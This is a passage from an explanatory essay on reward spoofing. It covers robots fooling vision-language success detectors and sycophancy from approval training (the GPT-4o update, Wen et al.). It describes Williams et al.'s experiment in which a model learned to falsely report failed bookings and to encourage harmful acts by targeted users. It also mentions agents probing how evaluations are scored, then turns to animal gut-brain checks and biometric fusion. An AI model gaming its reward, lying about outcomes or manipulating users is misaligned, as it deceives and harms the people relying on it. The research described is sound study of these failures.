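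OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this problem. Unlike an innate detector, the reward function had kept learning from new judgements, but that alone would not have helped much because the people making them had the same poor view.

### Accidental and deliberate spoofing

OpenAI describes such agents as tricking their evaluators, which is accurate about the effect but doesn't establish whether the robot intended it. Spoofing is *accidental* if training reinforced a behaviour simply because it scored well, in which case the system need not know that a detector exists. Spoofing is *deliberate* if the system chooses an action because it predicts that the action will trigger the detector without producing the target state.

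Changing the detector is one way to tell a habit from a planned trick. Suppose someone moves the camera to the other side of the table, and the robot can see the move but hasn't received any reward since. A robot acting from habit would put its hand where it always did, and the new camera angle would show the gap. A robot that had planned the trick would put its hand on the new line of sight on its first attempt.

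The 2017 case was almost certainly accidental. When the robot was still moving at random, a hand that happened to pass in front of the object would have looked more like a grasp than a hand off to one side. Raters would have preferred that clip, the reward function would have been fitted to their preference, and further training would have made the robot hover there more often.

### Robots that train on a model's verdict

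Roboticists have since begun to replace the human judge with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model receives the instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, then scores the attempt or labels it a success or failure.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 reward models on 2,831 episodes, mostly of real robots at work, and found that none did well across all tasks. In their simulated experiments, a reward model's accuracy correlated with the performance of the robot trained on it at 0.83.

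Newer models do well in some settings and much worse in others. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) had GPT-6 Astra judge 268 attempts by one type of robot arm, using four frames from each. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes it recognised and the share of failures it rejected, was 93.3 percent. On 459 attempts from other laboratories, with various robots and camera angles, the figure fell to 77.8 percent, which means the rates of missed successes and accepted failures add up to about 44 percentage points.

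Some of those errors penalize a robot that succeeds. Chen's own detector, which scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra in the unfamiliar settings, tended to underrate successes there. Sometimes the video doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. A person who labelled 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers had shared online found the outcome unclear in 65 of them.

Chen hasn't yet trained a robot on the detector's verdicts, but Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on the verdicts of other models in *SOLE-R1*. Their robots started from random movements on 40 tasks, mostly simulated, and a vision-language model supplied the only reward. With rewards from GPT-5, the robots succeeded at least half the time on only 7 tasks, and with rewards from Gemini, on only 5. On many of the other tasks, the robots earned high scores but almost never succeeded.

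The judge models mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, and a gripper near an object for a grasp. The robots learned to move the camera or the objects into positions that the judges confidently rated as successes, fooling a model much as the 2017 system fooled a person. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and attributed 42 percent of the failures under GPT-5 mainly to the judge wrongly reporting success.

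Their own model, SOLE-R1, was harder to fool, and robots trained with it reached the 50 percent mark on 24 tasks. Much of its resistance came from training on videos of robots failing. A version trained almost entirely on competent performances gave inflated scores to robots that hovered near the target or hid their failure from view. The drawback of SOLE-R1's caution was that its rewards could be too flat or noisy to learn from, which was the usual reason robots failed with it.

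An easier remedy is to require more confidence before counting an attempt as a success. *VLAW* (2026) used a model to judge whether a robot had succeeded, but the model answered "yes" too readily. *VLAW* therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of failures counted as successes, but a fake that convinces the model can still pass.

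### Opening the wrong drawer

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot's reward climbed during a nut-assembly task that it never completed. An engineer who checks the robot's work will notice this kind of failure. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is much easier to miss, because the robot also got better at its task.

In one experiment, a simulated robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A learned success detector called Robometer reported success in 89 percent of the attempts that opened the upper drawer instead, but in only 73 percent of those that opened the middle one. Training on Robometer's scores raised the robot's success rate by about 10 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, and the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer by about 11 points, from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's record of the middle drawer raised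 the success rate by about 14 points and left the wrong-drawer rate roughly unchanged.

The same thing happened when the trained programs were moved to a real robot arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials before training on Robometer and 24.2 percent after.

Robometer had passed the usual test beforehand because it separated successes from failures well overall. Most failed attempts achieve very little and score low, so it could do this even though it could hardly distinguish one drawer from another.

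Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises large changes in behaviour. The best behaviour under those terms multiplies the frequency of each attempt by

*e*^(*kr*)

and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the attempt's score, and *k* is larger when the penalty on change is weaker. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures.

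If *k* = 2 and every attempt has the average score for its kind, the multipliers are about 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-drawer failures and 1.4 for everything else. After rescaling, successes rise from 17 to 30 percent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, while other failures fall from 69 to 47 percent. The share of wrong-drawer failures can grow even if the detector scores them below successes, as long as it scores them well above the robot's other failures.

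So a robot can come to spoof its detector just by doing more of something it already did, with no model of the detector. The drawer experiment is therefore the clearest case of accidental spoofing. Full training also creates new behaviour, which the formula doesn't capture, but the formula did predict where the problem would appear. Luo and colleagues applied it in advance to three arrangements of a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube. It predicted the problem in one arrangement, and training there raised wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 percent, while wrong-cube stacks disappeared in the other two.

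Before training a robot, an engineer can score its attempts and check whether any kind of failure scores too well. This catches only ways of fooling the reward detector that already appear in those attempts, so it would miss any the robot invented later.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, then gave Robometer pictures of the result. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and training no longer made that failure more common.

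### Raters who approved wrong answers

Luo and colleagues point out that Shapira and others had identified the same condition for *sycophancy* in language models, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Developers train these models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Here the target state is a good answer, and the cue is an answer that looks good to a rater.

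Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human raters' judgements of a model's output differ from its actual correctness. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. Then they paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

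After the models were trained, people approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of their work, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. People had accepted 41 percent of wrong answers about stories before training with one reward model and accepted 65 percent after it. With another reward model, the figure rose from 47 to 70 percent. For wrong programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent.

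The trained models backed up wrong answers with invented evidence and argued for them more consistently. Their programs became harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests of their own, which even wrong programs often passed. This fits the training, which had rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

Wen and colleagues stress that nobody had set the models up to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. For the question-answering task, the code cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so the language model had little chance of learning to be right. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could only score how convincing an answer sounded. Wen told them that the limits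 on the reward model were part of the design.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in one of the three settings, with a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model showed no sign of gaining reward at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. That suggests the original effect was fragile. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model, though about a third of its problems were also missing some text.

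People in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, so the finding holds for those models. It is poor evidence about ordinary training, where a model can usually earn approval by being right, but better evidence of what training reinforces when honest work can't earn the reward. Reinforcement is enough to explain the results, because a model rewarded for passing easy tests will tend to pass easy tests set by other people too.

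### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval has caused trouble in a real product, and the clearest case is ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that had reached all users by 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

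The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings probably contributed but haven't been shown to be the only cause.

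The new version of the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But such trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so a model that had learned to collect approval would pass whether or not it had become more helpful. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, later called that the wrong decision, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

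Agreeable answers got more approval, and training produced more of them. Nothing in this account suggests that GPT-4o worked out how its training used the buttons.

### How researchers now measure sycophancy

Many recent measurements use a benchmark called ELEPHANT. Some of its questions come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Researchers pick posts whose writers the forum blamed, then record whether a language model takes the writer's side anyway or avoids giving a direct answer. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a 2026 study by Cheng and others on personal advice found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

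Other tests concern facts. One in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites an older result in which follow-ups as simple as "Are you sure?" made models change their answer 46 percent of the time.

These scores need careful interpretation. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers made human-written replies more open to the other person's view without changing their conclusions, and the replies' sycophancy scores rose. The test was meant to detect undue deference but responded to tone, much as a smile detector responds to a photograph. A model may also behave differently on a chat website than through a programming interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measures this difference with 1,000 posts.

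It isn't clear how much sycophancy comes from training on approval. *Sweet Talkers* notes that human raters, and reward models trained on their choices, often prefer a sycophantic answer to a truthful correction. By the rule that Luo and colleagues used for drawers, that preference can be enough to make sycophancy more common. But a language model also learns from human writing before anyone rates its answers, and some of its sycophancy may come from that writing. Training for other goals can also encourage it. A *Nature* paper of April 2026, which *Pander Score* (2026) cites, reports that training language models to be warm can make them more sycophantic and less accurate.

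### Training on simulated approval

An experiment from before the GPT-4o update isolates the effect of the buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the answers. After each round, they trained Llama on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

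In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist and rated it highly if it supported their wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, so it learned to encourage them to do it. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

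Few real people would rate a therapist that way, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users doing so. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. It then scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But with this filter, the booking model stopped lying about tickets and began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

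The researchers simulated all the users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a few real users who reward the wrong thing are enough to cause it.

### Whether the models planned it

Reinforcement alone could have led the model to single out the 2 percent, even though doing so looks deliberate. The model certainly learned to treat different raters differently. Encouragement earned a thumbs-up after a user showed certain traits and a thumbs-down otherwise, so the model came to encourage people with those traits. The effect persisted even when the users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible. The switch from lying to discouragement needn't have involved a plan either, because gentle discouragement was among the best-rated behaviour left once the filter had removed the lies.

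Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. In rare cases, it gave an openly harmful motive. The training hadn't included any written reasoning, so the model seems to have justified what it had already learned to do. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

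A version of the moved-camera test would be more informative. Researchers could tell the trained model that a gullible-sounding user now gives a thumbs-down to flattery, then check whether it changes its advice before any further training. A model that had only learned a habit would probably keep flattering.

Agents have become much more capable since these experiments. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how it was scored. An agent that succeeds at this could plan a trick before being rewarded for one, which the robot hand and the drawer-opening robot did not need to do.

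## How animals check taste and thirst against signals from the gut

The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object was rewarded from the picture alone, with no later measurement of whether the object had moved. When an animal eats or drinks, its body does make a later measurement. A sweet taste reaches the brain at once, but real sugar then passes through the gut and into the blood, where other sensors can respond to it.

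Hunger, thirst and the liking for sweetness all depend on reward detectors that respond to signals from inside the body, including tastes, gulps and the contents of the gut. These detectors are well suited to experiments because a tube in the throat or stomach lets a biologist give an animal the taste of food or water separately from its benefit.

### Reward as a fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the quantities that a body has to keep near some ideal level, such as glucose, water and temperature. Call the current level of each one *h*ᵢ, its ideal level or *set point* *h*ᵢ\*, and the whole list of current levels *H*. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its set points:

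*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The constants *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If eating or drinking changes the levels by an amount *K*, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

When *n* > *m* > 1, this formula fits several familiar facts. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and a large meal is more rewarding than a small one, though each extra mouthful adds less reward. A strong need also makes satisfying other needs less rewarding, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Going past the set point raises the drive again, so overeating is punishing.

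Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as it can to the set points, as long as it values early rewards more than late ones. Otherwise, an animal could let itself starve and then recover with no net loss of reward, because the punishment for growing hungry and the reward for eating again would cancel out.

If energy is the only quantity, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the shortfall. A mouse that is 10 units short has a drive of 100. A drink of sugar water that supplies 4 units reduces the shortfall to 6 and the drive to 36, for a reward of 64. A second drink reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 32. Half a drink more brings the mouse to its set point, for a reward of 4. The total is 100, and the mouse can't earn any more until it gets hungry again.

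### Estimating the benefit before it arrives

The reward described so far depends on the true state of the body, which would make it very hard to fake, but the body changes slowly. Ryan (2018), in *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, notes that drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation, yet animals drink about as much as they need. An animal that kept drinking until its blood recovered would drink far too much. A reward that came only then would also be hard to learn from, because the animal would have done many other things since drinking.

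Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain uses taste, smell and the feel of food in the mouth to form an early estimate of *K*, written *K̂*, and computes the reward from that:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K̂*)

The body still changes by the true *K*. In support, they note that dopamine neurons, which are thought to carry the brain's learning signal for reward, fire as soon as an animal gets unexpected food, before digestion.

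In an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals soon switched to it and pecked until they were no longer thirsty. For the other group, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. These animals never switched to the yellow key, although the water would have hydrated them just as well.

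The early estimate makes spoofing possible. Suppose the hungry mouse finds a sweetener that tastes exactly like the sugar water but contains no energy, so *K̂* is 4 and *K* is 0. The first drink earns 64, as before, but the mouse is still 10 units short, so the second drink earns 64 too. Ten drinks earn 640, more than six times what the mouse could have got from real sugar. Food stops earning reward when the animal is full, but the sweetener never fills it. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the appeal of saccharin to this kind of overestimate of what it will do for the body, and they stress that maximising reward keeps an animal healthy only if the estimate is unbiased.

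### Feeding and drinking without absorption

In *sham feeding*, an animal eats normally, but a surgical opening drains the food before it reaches the intestine. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) reports that a hungry rat with such a drain in its stomach will eat for hours without becoming full, but will stop if a small amount of food is placed in its small intestine. As with the mouse and the sweetener, the taste stays rewarding while the need remains.

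In sham drinking, by contrast, water in the mouth quenches thirst for a while even if none of it is absorbed. The brain cells responsible include a group in the subfornical organ, a small structure in the forebrain. These cells monitor the blood and make an animal drink. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* describes how they combine signals from the mouth with information about the blood to predict how a drink will change the body's fluid balance. Comparable cells for hunger, the AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, become less active when a hungry mouse merely sees or smells food.

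Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, recorded from thirst neurons during sham drinking, in which the animal drinks but absorbs no water. The neurons fell quiet within moments and stayed quiet for tens of minutes after the animal stopped drinking. The effect was larger when the animal had drunk more. Licking or swallowing alone didn't produce it, so the signal seems to require water passing through the mouth.

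The brain seems to subtract the expected water from the need straight away. If the mouse with the sweetener did the same with energy, its second drink would earn a reward of 32 instead of 64, even though its body had gained nothing. That would limit how much reward a fake could bring in one sitting, but the animal would be contented while it still needed energy.

The signal faded when Liu and colleagues repeated the sham drinking. They conclude that quick relief from thirst is a learned prediction of the body's future state rather than a fixed response to water. Experiments with concentrated salt water showed that the learning can go in either direction. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, reports the same fading in rats and finds that early fullness from food depends on detecting calories in the mouth, not on sweetness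 alone.

The quick signal for thirst is therefore a learned predictor, not an innate detector in the strict sense. Slower detectors further along the body provide the corrections that train it. This differs from the gosling, where a crude detector trained a better recogniser, because the thirst predictor is faster than the detectors that train it but less accurate and easier to fool.

### The gut's measurement of water and salt

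Salt water is a good test of this arrangement because it wets the mouth but makes dehydration worse. Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, gave dehydrated mice either plain water or concentrated salt water while recording from their thirst neurons. Both drinks quietened the neurons as the mice drank. The neurons stayed quiet after plain water but soon returned to their earlier activity after salt water.

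To find the source of this correction, the researchers bypassed the mouth and put fluids straight into the stomach through a tube. Water made the thirst neurons less active after about 105 seconds, and concentrated salt water made them more active. The response was proportional to the fluid's concentration and finished before any detectable change in the blood. Dehydrated mice that had received water through the tube didn't drink when the researchers then offered them water. When the researchers used light to switch the thirst neurons back on, the mice drank despite the water in their stomachs.

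The researchers also made the gut signal contradict a drink of pure water by putting salt into the stomachs of dehydrated mice before letting them drink. The activity of the thirst neurons fell during each bout of drinking and rebounded afterwards, as it had with salt water. The same dose of salt injected elsewhere in the body had no such effect. Much of the signal travels along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem, and cutting this nerve below the diaphragm greatly weakened the signal.

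Zimmerman and colleagues propose that drinking satisfies thirst in three steps. The mouth provides a quick estimate of volume, the gut then provides an estimate of concentration, and finally the blood changes. Some individual neurons receive all three kinds of information. Zachary Knight, who leads the UCSF laboratory behind this work, told Scientific American that hunger works in much the same way, with a very fast signal from the mouth or throat and another from the gut a couple of minutes later.

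In the 2019 account, the mouth's signal quiets thirst neurons briefly, and the gut's signal makes the effect last. But in Liu and colleagues' newer result, the neurons stayed quiet for tens of minutes without a signal from the gut. Perhaps an empty gut doesn't cancel the mouth's early estimate as quickly as a gut containing salty fluid does. If so, the gut check is better at detecting a drink with the wrong contents than one that never reaches the gut, and animals correct the second kind of error mainly by learning over many drinks.

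Animals also need the early signal, despite its faults. In a Caltech thesis, Augustine reports that mice drink too much when researchers disable neurons that respond to gulping. The gut and bloodstream of these mice still register what they drank, but apparently too late to replace the signal from gulping.

Relief from thirst may not be what makes drinking rewarding. In *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* (2019), drinking caused mice to release dopamine, but a fall in thirst did not. Artificially stimulating the neurons that quench thirst did not activate dopamine neurons either. These results count against a literal reading of Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which any fall in a drive such as thirst should be rewarding. They fit better with a reward computed, at least in the short run, from what the mouth detects. An agent could spoof such a reward even if its measure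 of thirst were accurate.

### Mice that prefer sugar they cannot taste

The later signal from sugar does seem to be rewarding in itself. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) used mice that lacked a gene needed to taste sweetness. According to Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008), the mice had 30-minute sessions with sugar water on one side of the cage and, on alternate days, plain water on the other. They were indifferent at first but came to prefer the sugar side. When both sides then offered plain water, the mice drank almost exclusively where the sugar had been.

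The researchers then replaced the sugar with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Normal mice drank it eagerly, but the sweet-blind mice never developed a preference for it. Dopamine rose in normal mice after either drink, but in sweet-blind mice only after sugar. Either taste or something later in digestion can therefore trigger reward in the brain.

A later experiment identified one group of neurons that this learning depends on. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports that sweet-blind mice chose the side associated with sugar 70 to 79 percent of the time. Sweet-blind mice without those neurons chose it half the time, the rate expected by chance.

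In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between glucose solution and the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice found equally attractive. The mice at first drank both at similar rates, but their preference shifted within a day, and after 48 hours they drank almost only the glucose. Mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

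The information travelled along the vagus nerve. Tan and colleagues infused glucose into the intestine and found about 200 vagal neurons that responded to it. Fewer than 1 percent of these also responded to the sweetener. When they silenced the brainstem cells that respond to sugar, the mice still chose either sweet drink over water, but they never learned to prefer sugar to sweetener. The mice therefore needed the gut signal to learn a preference between two drinks that taste equally good, but not to be attracted to sweetness.

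*The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) traced the signal to sensor cells scattered through the lining of the upper intestine, which connect directly to the vagus nerve and respond to sugar within seconds. The researchers bred mice in which green light would silence these cells, and built an optical fibre flexible enough to stay in a moving gut. The mice had already learned to prefer sugar to the sweetener sucralose. With the light on, sugar made up 59 percent of what they drank in an hour, compared with 91 percent for ordinary littermates under the same light. They drank about as much in total, and their preference returned when the light was off.

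The researchers used mice whose sensor cells became active under blue light, and switched on the light whenever the mice drank sucralose. The mice drank more of it, as if it were sugar.

Researchers have found similar mechanisms for other signals. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, showed that glucose in the intestine also rapidly activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes brainstem neurons that respond to fat in the gut but not to fat-free substances with a similar texture.

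These results show that Keramati and Gutkin's model needs a second estimate. In the pecking experiment, water that bypassed the mouth brought no reward, and Keramati and Gutkin extended this idea to food. But Berthoud and colleagues review many experiments in which rats and mice learned to prefer a flavour because it was paired with glucose delivered straight to the stomach. Some mice will lick an empty spout to get the infusion.

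The second estimate can correct the first. Suppose that after each drink of sweetener the brain moves *K̂* a fifth of the way towards the true value of 0. After ten drinks, *K̂* has fallen from 4 to about 0.43, and the reward for a drink from 64 to about 8. Real correction is less complete, because much of the attraction to sweetness is innate. Correction also depends on connecting the gut's signal to the right drink. Mice with two bottles take a day or more to work out which contains sugar, but when they have only one flavour at a time and glucose flows into the stomach as they drink it, they lick faster within ten minutes.

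### Fooling the gut as well

The gut's sensors are closer to the target state than the tongue's, but they also respond to a cue. Tan and colleagues offered mice MDG, a substance that resembles glucose but can't be used by the body for energy. It activated the same neurons as glucose, and the mice came to prefer it to sweetener. Fructose, which contains energy, activated few of these neurons and created no preference. The sensor depends largely on a protein that carries glucose into the cells of the intestine, so it detects the molecule rather than its calories.

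Another check may occur after the body absorbs glucose. Berthoud and colleagues note that glucose produces stronger preferences than MDG, possibly because it has further effects on dopamine once absorbed. They also note that the evidence for the vagus nerve's role is incomplete. In several earlier experiments, rats still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve below the diaphragm. The surgery may have spared some fibres, or the nerve may have regrown, but other routes to the brain could also be involved.

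Researchers can bypass the gut's sensors. Tan and colleagues engineered mice so that a drug would activate the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar. Given a choice of cherry and grape drinks, one sweeter than the other, the mice took only 18 percent of their drink from the less sweet one. When the researchers added the drug to that drink, its share rose to 61 percent. In mice without the engineered neurons, the share barely changed, from 19 to 21 percent. The drug acted on the circuit beyond the gut's sensors instead of imitating sugar in the gut, so by the definitions used here it is closer to wireheading than to spoofing.

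Mice will also work to switch on a light that stimulates their own vagal neurons serving the upper gut, according to *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, but only if the neurons are on the right side of the body. Their dopamine rises as they do so, even without food. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes an earlier experiment that stimulated the dopamine neurons directly. Mice normally prefer sugar to sucralose, but they preferred sucralose when it came with this stimulation.

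Accurate signals from the gut can also fail to stop an animal from eating. Keramati and Gutkin describe very palatable food by adding a bonus *T* that doesn't depend on need:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*) + *T*

If a mouse at its set point takes in another 4 units of energy, its drive rises from 0 to 16. For ordinary food the reward is −16, so the mouse should stop. If *T* is 20, the reward is 4, so it should keep eating. In simulations, agents that began 50 units short settled at the set point on ordinary food and above it on palatable food with the same energy content. Some drugs have a comparable effect in animals. Drugs that stimulate opioid receptors in part of the reward system make animals eat more fatty food, and some that act on dopamine receptors make them overeat long after the body has enough energy.

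Berthoud and colleagues report that infusing nutrients into the stomach can turn an innate dislike of a bitter or sour flavour into a strong preference, which persists for a long time without further infusions. An animal that learned to prefer a flavour from nutritious food could therefore keep choosing it after someone had removed the nutrients. The thirst signal, by contrast, faded with repeated sham drinking.

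Most of this evidence comes from rats and mice. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) warns that it doesn't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat. Tan and colleagues think the gut circuit may explain why four decades of artificial sweeteners have done so little to reduce people's sugar consumption. They suggest developing a sweetener that activates receptors in both the tongue and the gut, which people might be able to do if they know how the gut recognises sugar.

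## How much protection several channels give

A sweetener that activated the receptors in both the tongue and the gut would get past two of the body's checks on sugar. Engineers can build similar checks into a machine. The household robot could have, in addition to its camera, a microphone that picks up laughter and a wristband that measures the owner's pulse. If its program gave reward only when all three indicated a happy owner, a photograph in front of the lens would not be enough to earn reward. How well this works depends on how the program combines the channels and whether one trick can fake all their inputs.

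### Adding scores, voting and taking the minimum

Suppose each of three channels gives a happy owner a score of about 0.8 and a miserable one 0.1. The simplest rule is to add the scores, which gives 2.4 for the happy owner and 0.3 for the miserable one. But if the camera's score has no upper limit, the robot may find a picture that scores 5, much as Tinbergen's red rod outdid a real gull's bill. The total for a miserable owner is then 5.2, more than twice that for a happy one.

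Capping each score at 1 reduces this total to 1.2, so cheering the owner up becomes the better plan again. On evenings when the robot can't do that, it still gains by holding up the picture, because 1.2 is four times 0.3.

Under a majority vote, each channel outputs yes or no, and the robot gets its reward if at least two of the three output yes. Faking the camera's input is therefore useless unless the robot can fool another channel too. Under the minimum rule, the reward equals the lowest of the three scores, so the picture that scores 5 still leaves the reward at 0.1. The robot has to raise all three scores.

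The drawback of the minimum is that it misses many real cases. An owner who is reading contentedly makes no sound for the microphone to pick up. Suppose that each channel recognises a happy owner 90 percent of the time, that a fake fools each channel 10 percent of the time, and that all these errors are independent:

| Reward requires a yes from | Chance of reward, happy owner | Chance of reward, fake |
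|---|---|---|
| any one channel | 0.999 | 0.271 |
| at least two channels | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| all three channels | 0.729 | 0.001 |

Requiring all three channels to agree makes a fake 28 times less likely to succeed than under a majority vote, but the robot goes unrewarded on 27 of every 100 happy evenings instead of 3. If ten channels all had to agree, it would go unrewarded on 65 of every 100. The robot might also learn to interrupt the owner's reading with jokes, since only audible happiness counts.

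The stricter rule makes a working trick harder to find, but it also misses more rewards for honest work, which gives the agent more reason to look for one. By the earlier delusion-box arithmetic, a reward-maximising agent that looks a hundred steps ahead should test a trick once its credence that the trick works reaches about 0.26 if honest work earns 0.972 per step, but only about 0.026 if honest work earns 0.729.

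### Faking a face but not a fingerprint

Security engineers have studied the same problem in systems that check people's identities. A *multibiometric* system combines scores from two or more bodily traits, such as a face and a fingerprint. In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues and colleagues showed that faking one trait could be enough to get in. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes the common belief they challenged, that an impostor would have to fake every trait. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found that a combined system isn't always more robust than a single-trait system. For example, adding an easily fooled camera to a good fingerprint reader can give an impostor a new way in.

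The early experiments assumed perfect fakes. Rodrigues and colleagues simulated false fingers and masks by giving impostors scores drawn from those of genuine users, which Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues describe as a worst case. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) compared this assumption with the scores of physical fakes, which mostly fell between those of impostors and genuine users. In the paper's fitted model, photographs taken with the target's cooperation moved an impostor's score, on average, 78 to 91 percent of the way to a genuine user's. Photographs taken without it moved the score only about 38 percent of the way, as did wearable masks. Fake fingerprints moved it between 8 and 40 percent of the way, depending largely on the material.

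These differences can decide whether the system accepts a fake. Suppose that genuine users average 0.8 on each trait and impostors 0.2, and that the system adds the face and finger scores and accepts any total of at least 0.9. An impostor with a perfect fake face and their own finger scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and is accepted. A fake face that closes 91 percent of the gap also passes, with a total of about 0.95, but one that closes 38 percent fails with 0.63. A rule based on the lower of the two scores would reject all three attempts, because the finger still scores 0.2, but it would also reject a genuine user with a badly cut finger.

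Biggio and colleagues conclude that assuming fakes are perfect overstates the danger and leads engineers to design rules that are too strict. That conclusion is reasonable for impostors, but a robot that fools its own detector is closer to the worst case, because it can keep adjusting its fake as long as the score keeps rising.

### Learning a state's reward from somewhere else

A mathematical model shows what an agent needs in order to find out that a reward is false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state *s* a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1. The agent observes

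*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*))

where the *corruption function* *C*ₛ can distort the reward differently in each state. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. They measure failure by *regret*, the amount of true reward the agent loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

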